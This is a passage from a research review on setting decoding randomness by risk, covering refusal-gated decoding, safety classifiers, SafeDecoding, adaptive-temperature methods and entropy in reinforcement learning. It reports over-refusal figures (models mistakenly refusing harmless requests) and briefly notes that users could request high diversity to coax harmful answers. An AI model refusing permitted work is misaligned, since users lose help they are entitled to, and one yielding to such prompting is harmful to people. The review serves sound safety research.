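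To look for a mechanism, the researchers examined a feature (a recurring pattern of activation) associated with refusing in the same model. When a sample at $T=2$ repeated the first four tokens of the greedy refusal, the feature was active at 56% of those positions. When a sample began with a different listed refusal, the figure was 26%. This suggests that departing from the usual wording weakens the model's internal signal to refuse, but the researchers did not alter the feature to test whether it causes refusals.

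### Which refusals the gate misses

The gate sent 715 of the 8,512 greedy refusals to sampling in at least one run. Most of the resulting samples were refusals anyway, so at $T=2$ only 2.35% of all samples failed to preserve a refusal. Two language models, with a researcher to settle disagreements, sorted the 715 missed refusals by how they began:

| How the greedy answer began | Number |
|---|---|
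| Sympathy, a disclaimer or a statement of purpose | 263 |
| An objection to the request, such as a warning that it is illegal | 188 |
| An explicit refusal in words not on the list | 181 |
| An offer to help, followed by a refusal | 31 |
| Compliance, with no explicit refusal | 29 |
| Different wording when the gate ran | 23 |

Some of these gaps look easy to fix, such as the omission of "No, I cannot" from the list. An opening such as "I can help" is harder because it usually begins a real answer, so adding it would catch too many real answers. The researchers tried a softer gate that continues along a possible refusal if the model gives refusal words enough probability. It improved results only on WildJailbreak and took longer.

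The wording differed in 23 cases because servers do not always return the same greedy answer to the same prompt, so the gate saw a different answer from the one the researchers had recorded. A developer who wants the gate to make the same decision every time therefore also needs deterministic serving.

The judges' labels are another source of uncertainty. Three of the researchers labelled 50 answers by hand, 25 of which the panel had called refusals. They agreed with the panel on all 25 non-refusals but on only 20 of the refusals, so the 8,512 greedy refusals probably include some answers that most people would not call refusals.

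### Sending risky prompts to greedy decoding

The more obvious way to build the general scheme is to have a separate classifier assess each prompt and send the risky ones to greedy decoding. Howard and colleagues tested three such classifiers. The first was LlamaGuard-4, with 12 billion parameters. The second was a 3-billion-parameter model from *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026), trained to apply whatever safety policy a developer gives it. The third was a truncated polynomial classifier from *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), which reads the main model's activations and can use a more complex formula for difficult prompts.

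The table compares these methods at $T=2$. The added response time is for prompts the model answers, and the ranges cover all seven models and three test sets.

| Method | Greedy refusals kept | Added response time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 91.9% | none |
| LlamaGuard-4 | 95.3% | 4.5–18.9% |
| Shieldstral | 97.5% | 0.8–3.4% |
| Truncated polynomial classifier | 97.3% | 0–2.4% |
| Full greedy answer first | 98.3% | 93–99% |
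| Refusal-gated decoding | 98.3% | 2.1–4.3% |
| Refusal-gated decoding with activations | 98.1% | 0–0.9% |

Shieldstral and the polynomial classifier keep almost as many refusals as the gate and add no more time, but Shieldstral needs a second graphics processor. It was also one of the three judges, which could make its results look slightly better.

The gate's main advantage is that it rarely makes other answers deterministic. On JailbreakBench, Shieldstral and the polynomial classifier switched the model to greedy decoding on up to 77% of the prompts it would have answered, while the gate did so on at most 1.9%. JailbreakBench is a hard test for classifiers because it pairs each harmful request with a similar harmless one, so they would probably raise fewer false alarms in a chatbot that gets mostly everyday questions.

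A false alarm does fairly little harm here, because the user still gets the model's greedy answer and loses only variety. In at least 20 of the 21 combinations of model and test set, harmless prompts were slightly more likely to receive an answer with Shieldstral or the polynomial classifier than with the gate. The gate is therefore the better choice for protecting variety, but a developer may prefer a classifier if unnecessary refusals matter more.

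Correct alarms can do more harm, because greedy decoding always produces a harmful answer if the model's most likely tokens lead to one, as happened on many of the risky prompts that Wadhwa and colleagues tested. The gate sends such a request to sampling instead, which at least sometimes produces a refusal.

### Steering the answer towards refusal

*SafeDecoding* (2024) describes a method for making a model refuse more often. Its developers fine-tuned a copy of the model on refusals of 36 harmful requests. During use, the server combines the token probabilities of the original and the copy, which makes a refusal more likely at the start of an answer.

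Howard and colleagues compared it with the gate on Llama-3.1-8B at $T=2$. For each of the first two tokens, they chose the most likely token under the combined probabilities, then sampled the rest from the original model.

| Test set | Harmful requests refused: *SafeDecoding* | Gate | Harmless requests answered: *SafeDecoding* | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 99.7% | 92.3% | 33.9% | 86.4% |
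| XSTest | 98.1% | 96.3% | 56.2% | 86.5% |
| WildJailbreak | 93.4% | 75.7% | 70.9% | 91.9% |

On WildJailbreak's 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, *SafeDecoding* refused on average about 177 more harmful requests than the gate and answered about 211 fewer harmless ones. If a harmful answer is much worse than an unnecessary refusal, this could be a good exchange, and the gate can't make it. But the comparison may be unfair to *SafeDecoding*, because the available safety-trained copy was of the older Llama 3, and a matching copy might refuse fewer harmless requests.

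### Preserved refusals and prevented harm

The gate can preserve only the refusals that the model already makes. Across the seven models, about 17% of greedy responses to harmful requests were not refusals. For Llama on WildJailbreak, the figure was 26%. The gate offers no protection on these prompts and passes them to high-temperature sampling.

The gate also preserves the model's mistaken refusals. Of the 8,512 greedy refusals, 943 (11%) were to prompts the model should have answered. The share ranged from about 8% for Gemma-4-12B to 17% for Gemma-4-E2B. A user who gets such a refusal under ordinary sampling can try again and may get a useful answer, but with the gate, trying again usually produces the same refusal.

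The gate makes refusals more common because the user gets a refusal if either the greedy answer or the later sample refuses. Compared with ordinary sampling at $T=2$, the two versions of the gate raised the share of harmful requests refused by 0.4 to 10.9 percentage points and lowered the share of harmless requests answered by 0.2 to 8.1 points, depending on the model and test set. The trade-off was especially poor for Gemma-4-E4B on JailbreakBench, where refusals of harmful requests rose from 94.1% to 96.8% and answers to harmless ones fell from 76.6% to 68.5%.

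A lost refusal is often harmless, too, because the model can still give a vague or safe reply. Howard and colleagues put the rate of newly harmful samples at 0.72% to 1.40%, far below the 8.1% of greedy refusals that ordinary sampling lost at $T=2$. For one group of missed refusals, the 31 prompts on which the greedy answer began with an offer to help, the server drew 310 samples at $T=2$. Of these, 104 were coherent answers that did not refuse, but only 31 samples were harmful.

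The gate has no effect on risks that don't call for a refusal. Suppose a nurse asks about a drug dose and the greedy answer is correct. Because the answer isn't a refusal, the gate discards it and samples a new one at the high temperature, and the new answer may give the wrong dose. A gate for such cases would need an assessor that detects high stakes as well as forbidden requests.

The gate also doesn't distinguish refusals by severity, so it treats a refusal to write an insult the same as a refusal to help with a weapon. The activations contain some of the information needed to tell these apart. The researchers trained a classifier on Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the end of the prompt to sort harmful requests into ten overlapping categories, including violence, harassment and self-harm. Given a random request that belonged to a category and one that did not, the classifier scored the first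 higher about 94% of the time, averaged over the categories. A developer could use such a classifier to fix refusals only for the most dangerous categories, so that a user whose request for a rude joke was mistakenly refused could still get an answer by trying again.

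## Can randomness be set token by token?

A decoder can change its temperature at every token, and several methods that do so make answers more accurate or more varied. Developers trained most of these methods on mathematics, so they mainly reduce the risk of error. No study appears to have measured whether changing the temperature within an answer makes it less harmful.

Token-by-token control is appealing because one answer can contain both a sentence that could be worded many ways and a number that has only one correct value. A gate that acts on whole prompts, like the one Howard and colleagues built, has to apply the same randomness setting to both.

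### Finding the tokens where a random draw causes an error

Selective sampling, the method in *Control the Temperature*, chooses between greedy decoding and high-temperature sampling at each token. It defines the sampling risk of a partial answer $x$ as the accuracy lost by drawing the next token at random:

$$\text{s-risk}(x) = R(x) - \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\big[R([x,v])\big]$$

Here $R(x)$ is 1 if the model reaches the correct final answer by continuing greedily from $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $[x,v]$ is $x$ followed by the token $v$.

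In one school problem, a pair of football boots that normally costs ¥30 is on sale for two-thirds of that price. The model has correctly calculated that two-thirds of 30 is 20, and must now state the cost. It gives "20" a probability of 0.68 and "30" a probability of 0.32. After "20" it reaches the correct total for the shopping trip, ¥115, but after "30" it subtracts 20 and gets ¥105. The sampling risk at this position is therefore 0.32 at $T=1$ and would be 0.44 at $T=3$.

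To train a classifier that predicts this risk, the researchers took problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved correctly under greedy decoding. At up to 300 positions in each solution, they tried the eight most likely next tokens, completed each version with greedy decoding and checked the final answer. This requires up to 2,400 continuations per problem but no human labels, because a program can check the answers.

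The published labelling rule seems to contain a mistake. It separates positions with a sampling risk below 0.95 from the rest, but no position in the training data could have a risk above 0.875. In that data, the greedy token always leads to the correct answer, and its probability is at least 1/8 because it is the most likely of the eight tokens. The researchers probably meant to call a position risky when sampling there would reduce expected accuracy below 95%, which means a sampling risk above 0.05.

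The classifier is a linear function of the model's activations at the latest token. When it flags a position as risky, the decoder takes the most likely token. Otherwise, it samples at the chosen temperature with min-p truncation.

The researchers generated 25 answers per problem at a range of temperatures. They plotted accuracy against the variety of wording among correct answers and used the area under the curve as a combined score. A higher score means a better trade-off between accuracy and variety.

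| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | Prealgebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Entropy-based temperature | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Min-p | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Selective sampling | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

Selective sampling scored 11% to 20% higher than min-p, but the difference was small at temperatures of 0.5 or below. The method is therefore mainly useful to a developer who wants a high temperature and would otherwise lose accuracy.

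The entropy-based method in the table lowers the temperature where the model is fairly certain. It cannot distinguish high entropy caused by many good continuations from high entropy caused by doubt about the right answer, while the trained classifier can partly separate the two. The researchers did not test the opposite rule, using greedy decoding where entropy is high. Risky positions in their case study tended to have high entropy, so that rule might have done better.

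The classifier makes many mistakes. It scored a randomly chosen risky position higher than a randomly chosen safe one 73% of the time on GSM8K and 78% of the time on prealgebra. A version that looked only at the last ten tokens reached 72% on prealgebra, so much of the signal seems to come from the immediate context. The classifier does transfer between similar tasks. One trained on prealgebra beat min-p on GSM-Symbolic, and selective sampling also did slightly better than min-p on multiple-choice questions about law, history, philosophy and psychology. A developer would have to train a new classifier for each model.

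A more basic limitation is that the training data contain only problems that greedy decoding solves. When the greedy answer is wrong, $R(x)=0$ and the sampling risk is zero or negative, so the decoder should sample. Because the classifier is trained without such cases, it may choose greedy decoding anyway. This is the same problem as a negative $d$ in the two-output model.

### Learning the temperature from results

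Other methods use a small network to choose the temperature. *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* (Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. Its network takes the model's last activations as input and assigns a probability to each temperature on a short list, either once per answer or at every token.

To train it, they generated several answers to the same prompt at different temperatures and scored them with a reward model or by checking correctness. They then made the temperatures behind the best answer, $\tau^c$, more likely than those behind the worst, $\tau^r$:

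$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log P(\tau^c) - \beta \log P(\tau^r)\right)$$

The network learned to choose low temperatures for mathematics, high ones for creative writing and intermediate ones for general requests. Dhuliawala and colleagues report that it outperformed every fixed temperature they tried across these tasks. But training credits every temperature used in the best answer, including those that made no difference, so it provides only a rough signal about individual tokens.

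AutoDeco, from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The End of Manual Decoding*, predicts both a temperature and a top-p value from the activations $h_t$ at each step:

$$\hat{T}_t = f(h_t), \qquad \hat{P}_t = g(h_t, \hat{T}_t)$$

The two small networks $f$ and $g$ add only 1% to 2% to the response time. Wang and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained the networks to make the tokens of correct mathematical solutions as probable as possible. Ordinary top-p truncation gets in the way of this, because its sharp cut-off gives the training algorithm no indication of which way to move the threshold. During training they replaced the cut-off with a gradual penalty. If $c$ is the cumulative probability at a token, they multiplied the token's probability by

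$$e^{-30\,\max(0,\; c-\hat{P}_t)}$$

A token that passes the threshold by 0.1 keeps about 5% of its probability.

This training does not teach the model to be cautious. Suppose the top token leads the only alternative by a score gap of 3 and is correct a fraction $q$ of the time. The temperature that minimises the training loss makes the top token's probability equal to $q$:

$$T^* = \frac{3}{\ln\left(q/(1-q)\right)}$$

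The loss is lowest at a temperature of 0.65 if the top token is correct 99% of the time, and at 2.73 if it is correct only 75% of the time. Minimizing the loss therefore increases randomness where the model is overconfident, even though sampling at 2.73 would pick the correct token only 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for greedy decoding. Wang and colleagues noticed that simple training could produce unexpectedly high temperatures, and reduced the weight of tokens to which the model had assigned low probability.

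AutoDeco still improved average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems. Default sampling here means $T=1$ without truncation.

| Model | Greedy | Default sampling | AutoDeco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 44.7% | 43.9% | 47.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 31.8% | 35.6% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 54.2% | 57.4% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 69.9% | 69.2% | 71.2% |
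| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.9% | 60.8% | 62.1% |

The temperature also adapts to the task. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's average temperature was 0.61 on mathematics and 1.18 on creative requests, although the training data contained only mathematics.

It is less clear that changing the temperature within an answer matters. Wang and colleagues used the test answers to find the best fixed temperature and top-p for each test set, and AutoDeco came within one point of the score those settings achieved. A developer could not do this search in practice, so AutoDeco saves work. But its gains could come mostly from finding a good average setting for each task.

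Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for control at each token in *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*. They used reinforcement learning to train a small network that picks one of four temperatures at each token, rewarding it only if the final answer is correct. On the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from 71.3% with greedy decoding, the best fixed setting, to 78.0%. It reached 80.8% when the network was also given the number of tokens remaining. A version that chose one decoder setting for the whole answer gained only one or two points over the best fixed setting.

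When Su and colleagues gave the network only the entropy of the next token, accuracy was 72.0%, hardly better than greedy decoding. They could not find a simple rule that explained the full network's choices, although it tended to make sampling nearly deterministic where entropy was low. The lack of a simple rule is acceptable for mathematics, where a program checks the result, but in a hospital a developer would have trouble predicting when such a network will raise the temperature.

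### Asking the model to be less random

Wang and colleagues also found that AutoDeco responds to written requests for more or less variety. They added such requests to 100 questions and measured the average settings.

| Request | Temperature | Moved as requested | Top-p | Moved as requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | – | 0.84 | – |
| Low diversity | 0.48 | 99% | 0.75 | 99% |
| High diversity | 0.66 | 90% | 0.89 | 96% |

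The direction is reliable in this test, but the change is small. If "refuse" scores 0.5 points higher than "comply", lowering the temperature from 0.59 to 0.48 reduces the probability of "comply" only from 30% to 26%. Neither of the average top-p values would exclude "comply".

In an earlier version of the paper, *The End of Manual Decoding* (2025), the model followed such requests "only occasionally" until the researchers trained it specifically to do so. Even then, a request for no randomness lowered the temperature modestly instead of bringing it close to zero. The 2026 version presents the ability to follow these requests as an unexpected result of ordinary training and does not explain the difference. It still lists imprecise control through prompts as a limitation.

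A written request is therefore a poor substitute for setting the temperature directly in a high-risk context. It may also be open to abuse, since a user who wants a harmful answer could ask for high diversity.

### Closed questions and open ones

A simpler approach is to sharpen the distribution for questions with one correct answer and flatten it for open-ended ones. Yang and Zhao (2024), in *Are LLMs Aware that Some Questions are not Open-ended?*, first checked whether models already do this. They measured how peaked the next-token distributions were, on a scale where 1 means one token is certain. Llama 2 70B scored 0.983 on school mathematics, but its distributions were no more peaked on factual questions (0.949) than on creative writing (0.951).

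Their method trains a small network on 3,500 questions that people had rated by how deterministic the answer should be. The network turns a new question into a target $K$ for how peaked the answer's distributions should be. At token $t$, the decoder compares the average so far, $\kappa_t$, with the target and sets

$$T_t = 1 + \eta\,(\kappa_t - K)\,t$$

within fixed limits, where $\eta$ controls the speed of adjustment. If the answer has been too random so far, the temperature falls. This is close to the entropy-target version of the general scheme, with a rating of the question in place of risk.

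Compared with sampling at $T=1$, the method raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 21.0% to 29.8% on school mathematics and from 51.1% to 56.3% on factual questions. Gains were smaller for larger models, and Llama 2 70B's accuracy on mathematics fell from 62.7% to 61.5%. Scores for open-ended answers barely changed. Much of the improvement could come from using a temperature below 1 on closed questions, but Yang and Zhao report that the method also beat the other fixed temperatures they tried for Llama 2 13B.

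Whether a question is closed has little to do with how dangerous a bad answer would be. The rating guide gives the highest score to calculations and factual questions, so a trivia question would get the same score as one about a lethal dose. It gives the lowest score to questions that ask for an opinion, so "What do you think about stopping my medication?" would get a more random answer.

### More randomness at the start

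Another rule depends only on position. *Let it Calm* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts each answer at a high temperature and lowers it as the answer grows. The rule is designed for reinforcement learning, where a model needs varied attempts to learn from. Early tokens set an answer's general direction, so randomness there should produce different approaches, while randomness near the end mostly adds mistakes.

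*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation by one of the researchers, gives two supporting observations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's entropy fell as its answers to exam questions grew longer. In a separate test on a distilled R1 model, Yang generated several continuations from one point in an answer and took a majority vote. Branching early gave more accurate results than branching late. The dissertation illustrates the rule with a temperature that falls from 1.2 to 0.1.

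For harmful requests, this schedule adds randomness to the opening tokens, which is the worst place for it because they usually determine whether a model refuses. In the earlier example with a gap of 3, an opening temperature of 1.2 raises the probability of "comply" from 4.7% to 7.6%. If the model does start to comply, the low temperature afterwards makes it likely to follow the most probable continuation. A developer could avoid this by using a gate to settle refusals before applying the schedule, but no one seems to have tested the combination.

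The schedule may suit an agent better if the agent's most dangerous actions come late and the model already prefers safe ones. But agents do not always become more certain as they go. Yang found that unexpected feedback from the environment increased the number of plausible continuations at the next step. A rule based on position does not adjust for such surprises, though an agent may most need careful control when they occur.

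### From wrong answers to harm

All these methods depend on what their developers chose to measure. Zhou, Keuper and Fritz (2025), in *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling*, likewise weigh risk at each decoding step when they compare truncation methods, but their concern is the quality of open-ended text. To adapt selective sampling to harm, a designer could replace accuracy with expected harm. If $C(x)$ is the expected harm of continuing greedily from $x$, the harm added by a random draw is

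$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\big[C([x,v])\big] - C(x)$$

The formula is simple, but the labels are much harder to obtain. A program can check 2,400 endings of a mathematics problem the same way. For harmful text, the designer needs a judge that recognises harm and estimates its severity. For an agent, the designer may have to run each ending in a simulated environment, because a command that is harmless on a test database can be disastrous on a live one.

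A classifier trained on mathematics might still help in some dangerous contexts, because it has probably learned that digits are sensitive, and a wrong digit in a drug dose can kill. But its training would not teach it that "delete" is riskier than "archive", or that a correct step in a poison recipe is more dangerous than an incorrect one.

*Control the Temperature* acknowledges that it did not measure the effect on toxicity. The tests of AutoDeco and of the methods by Su and colleagues and by Yang and Zhao also measured accuracy or answer quality, so claiming that any of these methods reduces harm would be speculation.

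The nearest evidence on safety comes from *SafeDepth* (2026), which examines models that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens, and systems that adjust how much reasoning a model does. With the same prompts and decoder settings, these systems could behave quite differently from the original models on safety tests. The boundary between the requests they refused and those they answered moved, but they did not become uniformly more or less willing to comply. Changing the temperature is a different intervention, but this result is a good reason to repeat safety tests after adding a component trained only for accuracy or speed.

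Some systems already estimate harm at each token, but not to set randomness. Howard and colleagues mention a safety classifier that scores a partial response after every token and can stop it. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) describes a family of methods that make tokens less likely if they would probably lead to harmful text. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), a method for rewriting toxic text, the decoder compares the predictions of an ordinary model with those of a toxic one. The more the predictions differ, the more strongly it suppresses the toxic tokens.

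A designer could use any of these signals to set the temperature, but suppressing harmful tokens can help even where the model prefers them. *Detoxification for LLM* notes that a low temperature can preserve harmful patterns, while a high one can make the text less fluent or change its meaning. So its method generates versions at several temperatures and chooses among them using a toxicity classifier and a measure of how well each keeps the original meaning.

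## What does exploration in low-risk settings gain, and does it need randomness?

Exploration in low-risk settings helps a model find better answers during training and gives users more chances to get a good one afterwards. An ideal learner could explore without randomness, but current language models learn by sampling their own outputs, so they discover few alternatives once they are nearly deterministic. Most of the evidence comes from training on mathematics, code and simulated apps, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time. This evidence applies to the low-risk half of the general scheme, but none of the experiments varied randomness by risk.

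### Exploring where mistakes can be undone

An agent that learns by trial and error must try actions whose results it can't predict, and some of those actions do damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls this the problem of safe exploration and gives the example of a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. A robot that explores by choosing actions at random does nothing to avoid the outlet.

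They discuss six remedies:

- Train the agent on an objective that gives rare disasters extra weight.
- Start from expert demonstrations, so that the agent has less to discover for itself.
- Let the agent explore in a simulator.
- Confine exploration to situations where even the worst action does limited or recoverable harm.
- Allow an exploratory action only if a trusted policy could recover from it.
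- Have people check potentially dangerous actions in advance.

The approach closest to setting randomness by risk is to explore only in recoverable situations. A drone high above the ground can try unusual manoeuvres because a person or another controller has time to rescue it. For a language-model agent, rewriting a document is recoverable if someone has kept the old version, but sending it to a client is not. A designer could set a high temperature for rewriting and use greedy decoding for sending. This works only if the designer knows in advance which actions people can undo. People can rarely check every action by hand instead, because an agent may act too often and too fast.

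A deployed model with fixed weights doesn't learn from its random draws, so exploration helps only if a developer trains on the results or a user compares several answers. If each answer has an independent 30% chance of being right, ten answers have a 97% chance of including at least one right one, whereas repeating greedy decoding gives the same answer. But the user must be able to recognise the right answer, which is easier for a program that either runs or crashes than for medical advice.

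### How training uses up randomness

Reinforcement learning tends to remove the randomness it relies on. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, show that when an update changes the score of each token $i$ by $\Delta z_i$, entropy changes by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}_{i \sim p}\left(\log p_i,\ \Delta z_i\right)$$

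Training raises the scores of tokens in answers that did better than the average for the same prompt. If those tokens were already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. For example, two options with probabilities of 80% and 20% have an entropy of 0.50 nats. Raising the likelier option's score by 0.5 reduces entropy to 0.39, while raising the other's by the same amount increases it to 0.60. A competent model's successful answers consist mostly of tokens that were already likely, so entropy keeps falling. Some of this fall is useful. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes part of it to suppressing incorrect reasoning.

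Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics or coding. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%. They found that a simple formula linked accuracy $R$ to average token entropy $H$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. At $H=0$, the exponential equals 1 and accuracy reaches its ceiling, $b-a$. With $a=0.5$ and $b=1$, for example, accuracy rises from 36% at 0.25 nats to 47% at 0.05 nats, and it cannot exceed 50%. Once entropy is close to zero, further training barely raises accuracy unless something restores the entropy.

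Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 training steps of models in the Qwen2.5 family and forecast accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. Three training algorithms also produced the same curve. However, entropy and accuracy both change steadily during a run, so a close fit doesn't prove that the loss of entropy causes the ceiling. The formula describes training without any measure to preserve entropy, and they acknowledge that it may not be universal, since other researchers have seen different patterns.

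In the formula, accuracy is also highest at zero entropy. The formula is therefore an argument against letting a model become deterministic while it still has much to learn, but not against deploying a nearly deterministic model.

### What preserving entropy gained

If a few tokens with high covariance cause most of the collapse, a developer can restrain only those tokens. Cui and colleagues tested two ways of doing so. Clip-Cov excludes a small random selection of tokens with positive covariance from each update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for an open-source training library, gives their results on seven mathematics benchmarks. Compared with GRPO, a standard training algorithm, KL-Cov raised average accuracy from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter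 model. The larger model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition, rose from 21.8% to 36.8%, but its score on the easier MATH-500 barely changed. Exploration seems to help most on problems that the model's usual approach can't solve.

In 2026, Petrenko and colleagues tested entropy control on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps. One of their methods, ADAPO, adjusts a limit that many algorithms place on each update, which usually stops a token's probability from rising by more than 20% of its current value. Under that limit, a token at 1% can reach only 1.2%, while one at 80% can reach 96%. ADAPO raises the limit to as much as 32% when entropy falls below its starting level and lowers it when entropy is too high. Another method, REPO-R, gives extra credit to rare tokens in successful attempts and reduces the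 penalty for rare tokens in failed ones.

The table gives the average share of tasks that Qwen3-32B completed after three training runs with each method.

| Method | Normal tasks | Harder tasks | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67% | 46% | −57% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 71% | 49% | +27% |
| REPO-R | 73% | 54% | +7% |
| DAPO (fixed limit of 28%) | 73% | 52% | +298% |
| ADAPO | 78% | 58% | +102% |
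| RLOO | 77% | 61% | −36% |

Models trained with ADAPO completed 11 to 12 percentage points more tasks than those trained with GRPO. Models trained with RLOO did about as well as those trained with ADAPO, even though RLOO has no special mechanism to preserve entropy and they lost a third of theirs. RLOO trains only on attempts by the current version of the model, whereas the other methods reuse each batch for several updates. The best single run also used RLOO and completed 79% of the normal tasks and 71% of the harder ones.

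Preserving entropy didn't help the same model on AIME problems. The model solved 51% of the 2024 problems when trained with GRPO, 49% with REPO-R and 46% with ADAPO. With DAPO, its entropy rose more than sixfold and it solved 43%. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's developers had already trained it heavily for AIME, which would leave little to discover.

Petrenko and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on one task could still learn another. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on AIME problems and then on AppWorld, or in the opposite order. Models that had lost their entropy under GRPO did poorly at the second task, while those trained with REPO-R or DAPO continued to explore and improve. For a developer who expects to retrain a model, this is probably a better reason to preserve entropy than a gain of a few points on the first task.

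Petrenko and colleagues also found that entropy throughout training was a better predictor of performance than entropy at the end. Runs that differed only in their last steps performed about equally well. This suggests that a developer can keep a model random while it learns and make it nearly deterministic before using it for risky work.

Other results show that more entropy is not always better. In the experiments of *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method reduced entropy almost to zero early on, yet its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of MATH500 problems with greedy decoding, compared with 77.2% for the best method. In a long run at that size, Clip-Cov's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Rankings also depended on the number of attempts. DAPO had the best greedy accuracy, but KL-Cov solved more problems at least once in 64 attempts, 94.0% compared with 92.6%.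 *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes some runs in which low entropy was productive and others in which a model stayed random without improving steadily.

Some entropy collapses may result from imprecise arithmetic. Petrenko and colleagues' software rounded token probabilities to 16 bits, which made it harder for rare tokens to gain probability. The rounding affected the limits on fewer than 0.1% of tokens. When they corrected the rounding and switched to a more precise number format, DAPO's entropy rose rapidly in a setting where it had previously collapsed.

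### Why small risks accumulate over long answers

The traditional remedy for low entropy is to add an entropy bonus to the reward. This works well in many games and robot simulations, but *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) found weak or no gains for language models. *TRE* (trust region entropy) offers an explanation. An Atari game has about ten possible actions, and the game can usually continue after a random one. A language model chooses from about 150,000 tokens, nearly all of which would make no sense at a given point. The bonus raises the probability of all the unlikely tokens, including those that make no sense.

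Even tiny increases can matter. If 150,000 unsuitable tokens each gain a probability of one in 100 million, the chance of picking one of them rises by 0.15 percentage points at every step. A 512-token answer then has a 46% chance of avoiding them all, but a 4,096-token answer has only a 0.2% chance, by the earlier formula for accumulated errors.

To test this, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different bonus strengths and limits on answer length. On the MATH benchmark, mild bonuses helped when answers were short, but every bonus reduced accuracy at limits of 4,096 tokens and above. The strongest bonus did the most damage on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With a limit of 512 tokens, it reduced accuracy from 64% to about zero.

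A mild bonus changed accuracy much less than one might expect from the accumulation argument. At the 8,192-token limit used in the main comparison, it lowered MATH accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and raised it by 0.1 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. The argument depends on one bad token ruining the whole answer, but a model can sometimes notice and correct an error. The tests also used top-p truncation at 0.7, which normally removes unlikely tokens. The loss of accuracy therefore probably came more from what the model learned with the bonus than from stray tokens during the test.

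The proposed solution is to reward variety only among plausible tokens. One version considers the two most likely tokens, and another considers those that top-p truncation would keep at 99%. If only one token qualifies, there is no bonus. The 99% version raised the smaller model's accuracy from 57.0% to 58.3% on MATH and from 64.1% to 67.0% on Countdown. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 0.8 points on MATH and 2.9 points on Countdown. The researchers did not test larger models or very long answers.

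This keeps exploration coherent but doesn't make it safe. In the earlier refusal example, "comply" has a probability of 4.7%, so it falls within the leading 99% and the method would encourage it. The method therefore suits contexts that are already low-risk, and limiting it to those contexts would require training that ties entropy to context.

### Exploring without randomness

All these methods rely on randomness to explore. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, questioned whether exploration needs it in a 2025 exchange about policy entropy. He argued that, from a Bayesian perspective, an agent explores best by choosing the action with the highest value of information, meaning the expected benefit of what it would learn from that action. This requires no randomness unless several actions tie. His argument extends the earlier decision-theoretic case for deterministic choice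 to learning.

Demski also pointed out that low entropy need not mean rigid behaviour. For example, a teacher might speak with authority exactly when appropriate and admit doubt otherwise. Each situation determines what she does, so her policy has zero entropy, but she still responds flexibly. The other participant replied that such a teacher is well adapted to her present environment but might not be able to adapt to a new one.

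The reply gave the example of a teacher with a strategy $S$ that always works. About once in 50 times she uses a different strategy, $S'$, which always fails, and the punishment reduces its probability to one in 1,000. Then the environment changes, so that $S$ works only half the time and $S'$ always works. With a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 1 for failure, $S$ now averages zero and $S'$ averages 1. But she tries $S'$ so rarely that she needs many thousands of actions to discover that it is now better.

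The policy-gradient methods used in all the experiments above have this weakness. The average update is proportional to the probability of trying $S'$ multiplied by its advantage over her usual result, or about $0.001 \times 1$. In a softmax policy with two options and a learning rate of 0.1, these average updates take about 10,000 actions to raise the probability of $S'$ to 50%. If its probability had stayed at one in 50, about 570 actions would have been enough.

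A Bayesian teacher would notice that $S$ had begun to fail and consider whether $S'$ was worth a try. Suppose she has 100 lessons left and thinks there is a 10% chance that $S'$ now always works and a 90% chance that it always fails. If she tries it once and returns to $S$ after a failure, her expected gain is

$$0.1 \times 100 - 0.9 \times 1 = 9.1$$

She should therefore try $S'$ immediately rather than leave the choice to chance. If a failed trial lost her 1,000 instead of 1, the same calculation would give −890, and she should not try it. An agent that explores this way becomes more cautious as the stakes rise, without anyone adjusting its temperature.

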